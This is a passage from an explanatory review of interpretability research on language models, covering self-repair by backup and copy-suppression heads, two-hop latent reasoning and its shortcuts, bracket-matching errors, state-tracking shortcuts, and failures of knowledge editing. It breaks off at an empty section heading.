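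They repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small by changing the dose of two name movers. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Five were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89. On this measure, much of the apparent repair comes from a negative name mover subtracting less, and a smaller share comes from backups adding more.

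The two studies are more compatible than their descriptions suggest. Both find that backups contribute more when the name movers contribute less. A head with a negative slope can still support the answer overall, and Gong and colleagues' figures show that the backups already support "Mary" in the undamaged model, so they are not truly dormant. The studies disagree about how the response begins. A backup that switches on should stay at its usual level until the main signal has fallen far enough, whereas a counterweight should start rising at the first small reduction.

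Ahmad and colleagues' results at intermediate doses are evidence against a sharp switch, but they don't establish that the response follows a straight line. In the true-or-false experiments, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the withheld doses with about a quarter of the straight line's error (measured by chi-squared). The lines also stop fitting beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off. On the name task, averaging the output of one main name mover put it outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more name movers, which is consistent with both a sharp switch and a straight line. A better test would weaken all three name movers together in small steps and measure each backup's response, once with head 10.7 free to respond and once with it held fixed.

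One experiment suggests that backups and opponents respond to different things. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in Pythia models of several sizes. They removed the main heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The opposing heads subtracted less, as they do after an ordinary ablation. The backups hardly changed, although they had become stronger when the researchers ablated the main heads entirely. The backups therefore seem to react to wider changes in the computation. This doesn't contradict Ahmad and colleagues' lines, which include indirect effects, but it means that simple direct opposition describes the negative heads better than it describes the backups.

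### Opposing paths in an undamaged model

Head 10.7 performs copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. If the residual stream already favours a word that occurs earlier in the text, a copy-suppression head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to these heads' input with a neutral value, the heads attended about equally to both names, so copy suppression depends on what the model is about to predict.

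Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge. During training, a model's penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Suppose "Mary" is correct nine times out of ten and "John" is correct otherwise. A model that gives "Mary" 99% and "John" 1% every time has an average penalty of about 0.47, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has an average penalty of about 0.33. A head that reduces excessive confidence can therefore improve predictions overall, even though it usually lowers the right answer's score.

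Other components may serve the same purpose. The late feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it would have this effect. Ahmad and colleagues also cite earlier research on "entropy neurons", which reduce a model's confidence.

Some opposition is less specific. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes what the previous one wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. The paper suggests that layers may erase information because it was needed only briefly, or to make room for something else.

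Oskin measured how much components oppose each other at the output of 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters, six trained for the study and twelve from other developers. For each predicted word, Oskin separately added up the positive and negative contributions of individual MLP neurons and attention channels to the word's logit. In the median model, the negative contributions were seven times as large as the net result, so for a net contribution of 1, the components add 8 and subtract 7.

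This opposition need not come from a large circuit that promotes another word. Oskin searched for components dedicated to suppressing a particular alternative, using pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led the model to different confident predictions. If the first passage leads to word X and the second to word Y, then Y is the losing word in the first passage. In at least 95% of pairs, the components still gave the losing word a positive net push. It lost because the components promoting the winner were more active, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight components that opposed the losing word made it win in 8% to 26% of pairs, but Oskin reports that the removal would have helped any other word just as much.

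Oskin attributes most of the opposition to maintenance of the residual stream. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, regardless of which word the model is about to predict. This explanation is compatible with copy suppression, which targets the leading word, because Oskin looked for components that hold back a losing word. But it makes the raw total of negative contributions a poor measure of hedging.

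### Repair in small and large models

Opposing heads can make a damaged model look healthier than it is. Gupta and colleagues investigated this in connection with compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing their weights less precisely (quantization) or by removing parts of them (pruning). They compared six Pythia models that had all trained on the same data. In each, they identified the heads that retrieve the correct name, damaged them, and divided the resulting change in the margin into separate parts:

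$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost, and $H$ is the harm that remains at the output. $R$, or release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than before. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, including the backups, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

The table shows their results for 2,000 sentences after ablations chosen to remove about 0.8 logits in each model. The backup column combines their separate figures for heads and MLPs.

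| Pythia model | Lost $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Normalization $N$ | Harm $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

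The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and ended with a slightly larger margin than before. The three larger ones repaired about a third to a half of it, with the drop occurring abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model recovered mainly through release, while the next two recovered almost entirely through the backup response.

Gupta and colleagues link the decline in release to weaker initial suppression, which leaves less to release. In the undamaged 410-million-parameter model, copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits from the margin, or 25% of it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they subtracted 0.2, or 5%.

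The researchers suggest that small models overshoot and then correct themselves. In the four smaller models, the logit lens shows the margin between the correct name and the other name rising above its final value partway through the layers and then falling. In the two largest, the margin is highest at the output. Suppression and overshoot tended to rise and fall together during training, but the researchers did not intervene on either, so one may not cause the other. When they compared the correct name with the average of all other words instead, the overshoot disappeared.

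The large models still have useful backups. When Gupta and colleagues held the selected backup heads of the largest model at their original outputs, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of its attention heads was only 0.07. They suspect that some responses cancel out, but have not tested whether this explains the difference. The positive response was spread over 34 heads in the largest model, compared with a single head in the 1-billion-parameter model.

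Compression gave similar results. When the researchers reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, 55% of the lost contribution appeared as harm in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. In OPT, another family of open models, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. They also pruned half of the eligible heads. Repair declined with model size when they removed many of the most important retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when they removed heads at random.

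If this holds more widely, a compression method that does little harm to a small model could do much more harm to a large one. However, the experiments covered only one task and left the copy-suppression heads unchanged, whereas compressing a whole model would affect them too.

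## How often models skip the middle step in multi-step questions

A correct answer doesn't show which path produced it, because several paths can promote the same word. Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model might recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, and a learned association between the two gives the same answer without involving the year.

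Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two lookups, or hops. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts. Researchers make the model answer immediately to test whether it can connect the facts internally. If it could write out its reasoning first, which is called chain of thought, "1984" would appear in the text, leaving only a one-hop question.

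### Detecting a skipped step

As a precaution, researchers can drop every question whose starting point and answer occur together in the training text. This would exclude the Johansson question but might keep one about an obscure person born in the same year. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually search other large text collections instead. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) considers filtering at this scale too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorisation.

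A model might also guess the right answer even if the prompt left out Johansson's name, because the United States has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country. A guess filter removes questions that a model can answer from such an incomplete prompt. A correct answer to the two-hop question is also suspect if the model gets one of the underlying facts wrong, such as the year Johansson was born.

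Researchers can also look for the bridge entity in the residual stream. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Patchscopes. They copied the state at one layer and position into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, after a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). If the model then describes the placeholder as, for example, the year 1984, the copied state contained that year. This shows that the information was available, but not that the model used it.

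Patching can test whether a model relies on the year. If it does, replacing the representation of 1984 with that of 1992 should change the answer to "Spain". If the answer stays the same, the model may have used an association, or the patch may have missed a second copy of the year. The success rate of Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps therefore doesn't measure the share of questions that Claude models answer in steps.

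### Measured rates of composition

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured the two hops separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether mentioning the song increased the model's internal recall of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening that recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother. For some types of question, they found signs of the whole two-hop path in more than 80% of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

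These tests did not remove questions that a model could answer by association. In 2025, Yang, Kassner and others introduced SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions designed to do so. They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training, along with those that a model might guess or answer from a partial match. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them:

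$$\text{composition rate} = \frac{\text{both facts and the two-hop answer correct}}{\text{both facts correct}}$$

The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning, so they often had stored facts that they could not combine internally. The bridge entity also appeared in the models' internal states more often for question types with higher composition rates.

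*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, makes these results sound more general than they are. It says that performance drops by nearly a factor of three once questions with direct shortcuts are excluded, but doesn't specify which models or questions this figure comes from. It is a poor general estimate when composition rates range from 5% to 80%. Even a large drop wouldn't prove that the model had answered the excluded questions by shortcut. Names that often occur with the answer tend to belong to famous people and places, so the remaining questions may be harder. The survey also claims that shortcut-prone questions bypass the bridge entity entirely, but the decoding experiment compared countries with years, not questions with and without shortcuts.

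Longer chains are harder, but perhaps not as much harder as one would expect. Liu and colleagues sorted questions from MQuAKE, which link up to four facts, by whether the model knew every fact and whether it answered the full question. Their counts give these composition rates:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

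If Llama connected each pair of neighbouring facts independently with a 59% chance of success, it would answer about 35% of three-hop questions and 21% of four-hop questions. It did better than that, and so did GPT-J. MQuAKE has no co-occurrence filter, so some of the longer questions may have answers that are easy to guess or that models associate directly with the starting point. The longer questions may also involve better-known facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

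Questions about letters make direct associations less likely. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, for letters at particular positions in unstated names, such as the last letter of the name of Haryana's capital. The capital of this Indian state is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h", which few texts would connect with Haryana. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek answered 61% of such questions correctly and Kimi 69%. A model can still guess common letters, so these figures don't give the exact share of answers that depended on the name.

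Balesni and colleagues avoided real-world associations by inventing facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They paraphrased each question and answer in the training data 30 times. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the two-hop question, which requires both facts, so that the models could learn to connect them. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the individual facts and mostly combined them correctly when they reasoned in writing, but otherwise did no better than chance.

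Models did better when only one of the two facts was new. For example, Llama 3 8B was taught that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked to name the creator of that person's favourite language, which it could have learned in its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew. Balesni and colleagues consider the result conclusive evidence that language models can do two-hop reasoning internally, because no training text could have linked the fictional person to the real creator.

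Models could also answer questions about two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts shared a training document, the researchers suspect that seeing "Russ" before "Showing" taught the model to predict one directly from the other. A model might do well on real-world questions for the same reason, since texts often state related facts together.

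### Explanations for success and failure

According to the hop-by-hop account, early layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to look up the answer. If so, the bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than the answer, and replacing it should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found both in Claude models. But Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact, so hop-by-hop processing can't be the only route.

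Biran and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the second hop often comes too late. A transformer runs its layers in order, so if it identifies the bridge entity in layer 20 but stores the second fact in layer 10, it can't go back to retrieve that fact. If this is the problem, copying the later layer's state into an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tried this on questions that models had answered wrongly and corrected up to 66% of them, according to Brauer and colleagues. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to an average success rate, because it counts a question as corrected if any of the attempted copies led to the right answer.

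Balesni and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have answered about half of the questions about invented facts correctly. The models did no better than chance. The researchers then trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, which ensured the right order, but the model still couldn't combine them. Training the model to represent the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either, because it learned to do so only for the training questions.

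Brauer and colleagues' main experiment also suggests that limited depth isn't the whole problem. They placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the letter questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. They also cite a test by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no extra layers, so the longest chain of successive steps it can perform stays the same. Filler might still help the model find the bridge entity in an earlier layer, which would fit Biran and colleagues' explanation.

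Sometimes a model retrieves both facts but doesn't combine them. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). When it answered correctly, the logit lens showed the two numbers at the filler positions and then their sum in the last layers. The lens still showed both numbers when the answer was wrong, but not the sum. The model can look up these numbers in either order, so this failure doesn't depend on one lookup finishing before the other.

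The researchers tested whether the model used the information at the filler positions. In sums with one fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, they copied the internal states at those positions from one question into a second that differed only in the fact. With 100 dots as filler, the model gave the first question's answer to the second question in 13% of cases. That answer's typical rank among the possible next tokens rose from 96th to 11th. The filler positions therefore influenced the model's answer but usually didn't determine it.

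Liu and colleagues offer a third account, in which the model recalls many related items at once and selects an answer from them later. Shallow MLP layers do much of the recall, and deeper attention layers extract the information needed to answer the question. The words of the question can trigger recall of a likely answer at the question's last token, before the model has worked through every bridge entity. This resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in one-hop questions.

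The main evidence is the order in which items become readable with Patchscopes. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was first readable at the starting name in layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token in layer 10.1, as expected if the model works hop by hop. For four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity in layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The inversion remained in Llama's four-hop questions after they filtered out unreliable readings, and it became more common as chains grew longer.

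To see whether early recall affects the answer, they added noise to the representation of the starting name and recorded how this changed the states at every layer and position. They then inserted these disturbed states one at a time into a normal run and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{patched}}$$

In the shallow layers of GPT-J, disturbing the last tokens had a larger effect than disturbing the starting name, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, the stronger model, the last tokens had much less influence than the starting name. Liu and colleagues infer that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions, where a chain of steps is less reliable.

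This fits the slow decline in the MQuAKE rates, but the comparison involves only two models, which differ in more than strength. The order in which the bridge entity and the answer become readable also doesn't follow the same pattern as the intervention results. On four-hop questions, GPT-J's first bridge entity became readable in layer 5.4 on average and its answer in layer 9.5, so the weaker model showed the expected order. An answer that is readable early may also be only a plausible guess, which a slower chain of steps then confirms or replaces.

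The three accounts are compatible if models have several routes, as Haiku does in the Dallas case. Early recall can suggest an answer while the steps are still under way, and the steps can fail because the model retrieves the bridge entity late or later layers can't use it. Pan and colleagues mention another possibility, reported by Yu and colleagues, in which the bridge entity gets a higher logit than the answer. In the Johansson example, the model would then output "1984".

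### What training has to include

Researchers can see when composition emerges by training models from scratch. According to Pan and colleagues, it often appears suddenly, long after a model has memorised its training examples. It appears sooner when the training data have a higher ratio of combined facts to single ones, but ordinary text often contains too few combined facts. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of hops, though training on easier questions first reduces it.

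A model trained on arithmetic can learn a shortcut instead. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Tianhe Lin, Xie and others trained small GPT-2 models on chains of calculations. The models learned to work through the steps when the premises were in a fixed order, but learned a less general rule when the order varied. Pan and colleagues describe this rule as a "bag-of-words" heuristic that ignores the order of operations even when order matters. If $x = 3 - 1$, a model can find $x + 8$ by adding 3, −1 and 8 in any order, without calculating $x$. The same method fails for $8 - x$, where the signs of 3 and −1 have to change.

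Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied which facts a model can combine. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, giving each entity 20 relations to other entities. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. In the table, those facts are labelled "practised" and the rest "isolated". None of the test questions appeared in training.

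| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

So the training data had to include two-hop questions that used the second fact, but didn't need to include any that used the first. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what different layers learn. When the model learns an isolated fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity isn't available until about layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which they haven't learned to do for a fact learned only in isolation.

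Two tests support this explanation. In the first, a linear map predicted the final state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass the answer on, but did clearly worse for two-hop questions. In the second, the researchers trained the upper layers to answer isolated facts from internal representations instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed, although the training contained no two-hop questions.

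They achieved a similar improvement by sharing weights between the bottom four layers and the top four, and feeding the model's output back in for a second run. Any fact stored in the lower layers is then available again after the model has found the bridge entity. With this design, the model generalised to all four kinds of question. This supports Biran and colleagues' idea that the second lookup often comes too late for the layers that could perform it.

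The findings may also explain the results with invented facts. The models failed when Balesni and colleagues tested two new facts, the second of which was isolated. When only the first was new, the model may already have learned to use the second, because ordinary text contains many indirect references to things like programming languages. The same could be true of countries, which appear as intermediate steps in text more often than years do, though nobody has tested this explanation of the SOCRATES results.

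It is less obvious why training second facts into Llama's upper layers didn't help. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge entity in two mismatched ways. It learns "Hay" as the answer to one question and as the start of another, and nothing in the training makes its representation of the answer usable as a starting point.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to remove this mismatch by adding a third kind of training example, the identity bridge, in which the model is given a bridge entity and must repeat it ("Hay" → "Hay"). They trained models on single facts and these repetitions, but no two-hop questions. When the first facts were all of one type, such as marriage, models in the style of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy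 fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the repetitions, accuracy closely followed the share left intact.

This looks like composition, but the researchers found that the models had learned a direct link from the starting point to the answer. They showed how with a simplified one-layer model, whose accuracy declined in much the same way as that of GPT-2. It has a table $W$ with a row of logits for each input token, and it adds up the rows of the tokens in the question:

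$$\text{logits} = \sum_t W_{x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Many such tables would fit the training examples. Gradient descent favours one with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), which tends to build its rows from a few shared patterns. The row for "Hay" has to promote both "Hay" and "Showing", because the model learned to repeat the name and to give Hay's birthplace. The row for "Russ" has to promote "Hay". The simplest solution reuses the same pattern, so "Russ" promotes "Showing" as well.

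With invented numbers, the question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse gives these logits:

| Source | Hay | Another person | Showing | Another town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russ" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "married to" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "born in" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

"Showing" gets the highest logit even though the model never looks up Hay's birthplace. Without the repetitions, "Russ" would promote no town more than any other. More types of fact cause trouble because each logit is a sum. If Russ has a boss from a different town, his row promotes both towns, and the amount that "married to" adds to a given town's logit doesn't depend on who the question is about. The table therefore can't, in general, distinguish the spouse's birthplace from the boss's.

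In Lin and colleagues' experiments, "Russ" and "Showing" would never have appeared in the same training example, so the question would have passed a co-occurrence filter and the answer would have counted as composition. The same kind of link could explain some of the 20% that Balesni and colleagues observed, since learning that a fictional person likes Scala might also connect that person to Scala's creator. In the identity-bridge paper, correct two-hop answers from fine-tuned mainstream language models also coincide with a direct link between starting point and answer. To tell such a link from a second lookup, researchers would have to change only the bridge entity inside the model and see whether the answer changes with it.

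## How shortcuts produce wrong or unexpected answers

A direct link and a chain of steps give the same answer to most questions. When they disagree, the output depends on which path adds more to the logits. Researchers have traced such conflicts in models ranging from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they have confirmed only some of their explanations by intervening in the model.

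### A head that can't tell "in" from "at"

In a one-layer, attention-only model, the head that attends from "in" back to "keep" and promotes "mind" can make a predictable mistake. Suppose the same head also helps to complete "keep ... at bay". Because separate weights control where the head attends and what it writes, its push towards a next word is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{push} = \text{attention}(\text{current} \to \text{keep}) \times \text{score}(\text{keep} \to \text{next})$$

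Say the attention is 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and the scores are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay":

| Current word | Push towards "mind" | Push towards "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

After "keep ... at", the head favours "mind" over "bay". Changing the attention only scales the head's scores for both words by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order. A head that supports the correct phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also support "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

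The right word can still get the highest score, because the direct path adds its own scores for what usually follows "at". If it adds 1 to "bay", the totals are 2.2 for "bay" and 1.6 for "mind". A second head could also handle "at" separately, so the mistake comes from using one head for two phrases. Sharing a head may still be worthwhile in a model with few heads.

Unwanted combinations like these are common in the weights of trained one-layer models. Anyone can confirm the push by calculating it from the weights, without an intervention. The original analysis did not determine how much it reduces accuracy. Larger models have more components that could mask the mistake, though perhaps not completely.

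### Reliable heads outvoted on closing brackets

A larger model can contain a head that identifies the right answer and still get it wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on a simple coding task, completing lines such as `print(str(str(str(482` with the right number of closing brackets. The models' tokenizers treat one, two, three or four closing brackets as a single token, so the task is a choice between four tokens. Every model was always right when the answer was one or two brackets, but most did badly on three or four. All four GPT-2 models scored 0% when the answer was four.

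The researchers applied the logit lens to individual heads and neurons at the last position to see which of the four tokens each one promoted most. In CodeLlama-7b, head 0 of layer 30 was right almost every time, regardless of the number of brackets. The whole model did slightly worse, averaging 96%. Of its 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy for just one number of brackets, six did so for two numbers, and only head 0 of layer 30 did so for all four.

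A neuron can only scale or reverse one fixed vector, so it promotes the tokens at one end of a fixed ranking or the other. One CodeLlama neuron has a negative activation when the answer is a single bracket, which promotes the right token. When the answer is four brackets, its activation is positive, which promotes the right token but also the token for three brackets.

As in factual recall, the output is the sum of many such contributions, and Rai and colleagues argue that errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they ranked each model's heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the most reliable ones by a factor of 1.1 to 2. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on the three- and four-bracket tasks from 0% to about 100%. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four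 brackets. The researchers could not explain this exception. Amplifying only neurons had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

So these models already had the right answer available internally, and a modest change was enough to make them produce it. This is weaker evidence that unreliable components caused the errors, since boosting the right token would help whatever the cause. Weakening the unreliable components would be a more direct test. The jump from 0% to 100% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the test prompts for each number of brackets differ only in a three-digit number, so a small shift in the logits can correct nearly all of them at once. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit.

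In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping groups of four heads fixed the errors, restoring accuracy to about 100%. Amplifying heads that are important to the task could also lower accuracy, however. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy to about 100%, but adding five that work at earlier positions in the prompt reduced it to 4%.

The method had mixed effects on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, amplifying 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1% but hardly changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia. When the researchers ranked heads for arithmetic instead, Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong. Amplification presumably can't help if a model has no reliable heads for the task.

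### An intermediate result that competes with the answer

Sometimes a path computes a useful intermediate result but also promotes that result as the final answer, which would be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for this prompt, features for 4 + 5 activate features for 3 × 9, which lead to 27. The features for 4 + 5 also directly raise the logit of "9", as they would if the prompt contained only the sum.

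Another group of features responds to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied. These features strengthen both lookups and activate a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result. That feature suppresses the output "9" more than any other output, so it may keep the model from answering too early. However, its effect in the graph is weak, and the strongest suppression of "9" comes from error terms, which researchers can't interpret.

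The correct path determined the answer here, but we don't know why the other path didn't. The researchers report no intervention on this prompt. One could suppress the feature that marks 9 as intermediate and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer "9".

Yu and colleagues found failures in two-step questions where the bridge entity gets a higher logit than the answer. These failures look like the same contest with the opposite result. Pan and colleagues report that Yu's team located the problem in the upper layers, at the position of the first relation, and then added a mechanism that lets lower layers use what higher layers have computed at other positions. Accuracy improved substantially, which fits the explanation from Yu's team, but the mechanism would also help if the second lookup came too late.

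### Shallow substitutes for tracking a state

Some tasks require a model to keep track of something that changes with every new input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied these tasks in a general form:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ inputs, $\sigma_t$ is the latest input, and $\delta$ is the rule for updating the state. For a light switch, the state is on or off, and each input is "press" or "do nothing". The obvious method is to update the state once per input. A transformer that did one update per layer would then need 1,000 layers for 1,000 inputs.

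Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs. Such a solution must give the right state for every possible sequence of a given length, unlike a learned shortcut in the usual sense. One such solution combines inputs in pairs. With eight inputs, the first round produces four instructions that each cover two inputs, the second produces two that each cover four, and the third produces one that covers the whole sequence. A thousand inputs need only ten rounds.

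The paper proves that a shortcut of this kind exists for every task with a fixed number of states. For many of these tasks, the number of layers needed doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Tracking a position on a line with a wall at each end takes only two layers, however long the line. The main exceptions are tasks such as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, which need more layers for longer sequences unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are actually the same.

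One layer is enough to solve the light switch problem. Attention averages over the inputs to find the fraction that are presses, and the MLP computes whether the number of presses is odd or even.

Shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way on a wide range of these tasks learned shortcuts that worked, but they did poorly on inputs unlike those in training, including sequences of unfamiliar length. The light switch example suggests one reason. In a sequence of 40 inputs, 20 presses give a fraction of 0.5 and 21 give 0.525, and the MLP has to produce different outputs for the two. In a sequence of 400, the fractions for 200 and 201 presses are 0.5 and 0.5025. Training only on the shorter sequences doesn't require the MLP to distinguish fractions that close together.

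Updating the state one input at a time would work for a sequence of any length. A model with fewer layers than inputs can't do this in a single pass, so its layer count is enough to show that it takes a shortcut, but identifying the shortcut would require an intervention. Liu and colleagues found that transformers could learn the step-by-step method if they were trained to write down each state and to focus on recent tokens.

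Later research has found similar behaviour in pretrained language models. A survey by Pan and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which such models guessed a plausible-looking answer when given distracting information. After fine-tuning, they instead retrieved the intermediate items in sequence. The survey also covers work by Cabannes and colleagues on "iteration heads", which attend to results the model has already written and carry them forward, so that written reasoning works much like repeated state updates.

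Writing out the steps is only a partial remedy. Stechly and colleagues tested this on planning problems about stacking blocks and found that it helped only when the examples in the prompt closely matched the test problems. The benefit declined quickly once the problems became more complex than the examples.

The one-layer solution shows that a transformer of fixed depth can solve the light-switch problem, known as parity, as inputs get longer if its MLP is wide enough to distinguish every possible count. Pan and colleagues also list parity among the problems that such a transformer can't solve, which is too simple. For parity, the practical difficulty is learning a solution that still works at new lengths.

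### Edited facts and surviving associations

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question, ideally without affecting anything else. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model should then answer "Oklahoma City". But the edit may leave the direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" untouched. If that association adds 3 to the logit of "Austin", and the edited two-step path from Dallas to Oklahoma to Oklahoma City adds only 2 to the logit of "Oklahoma", the model still answers "Austin".

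According to Pan and colleagues, Ju and colleagues attributed many failed edits in 2024 to "shortcut neurons", which link the first item in a chain directly to the last. This fits the earlier finding that models can still answer some multi-step questions after losing their knowledge of the first fact.

If an edited model still gives the old answer, that doesn't prove a direct association produced it. Suppose the edit makes Houston the capital of Texas. The layers that answer the simple question may now give "Houston", while the later layers that perform the second lookup in a two-step question still hold the old fact. The model would then answer "Austin" to the two-step question even without a direct association. Zhang and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, because their model couldn't use a second fact in two-step questions if it had learned that fact only in isolation.

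Disabling the suspected shortcut neurons after the edit would help distinguish the two explanations. If the neurons are responsible, the new answer should appear. If the later layers still hold the old fact, the model should keep answering "Austin" or become less confident without switching to "Houston".

Another option is to strengthen the two-step path. Pan and colleagues report that Li and colleagues traced many failures of multi-step reasoning to intermediate results that the model generated or used badly. Li and colleagues' editing method, CREME, which changes specific attention modules, improved multi-step answers with little effect on unrelated predictions. It was tested on ordinary reasoning failures, but it could also help with failed edits, because the correct path only has to outweigh the shortcut.

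### A familiar name and a wrong paper title

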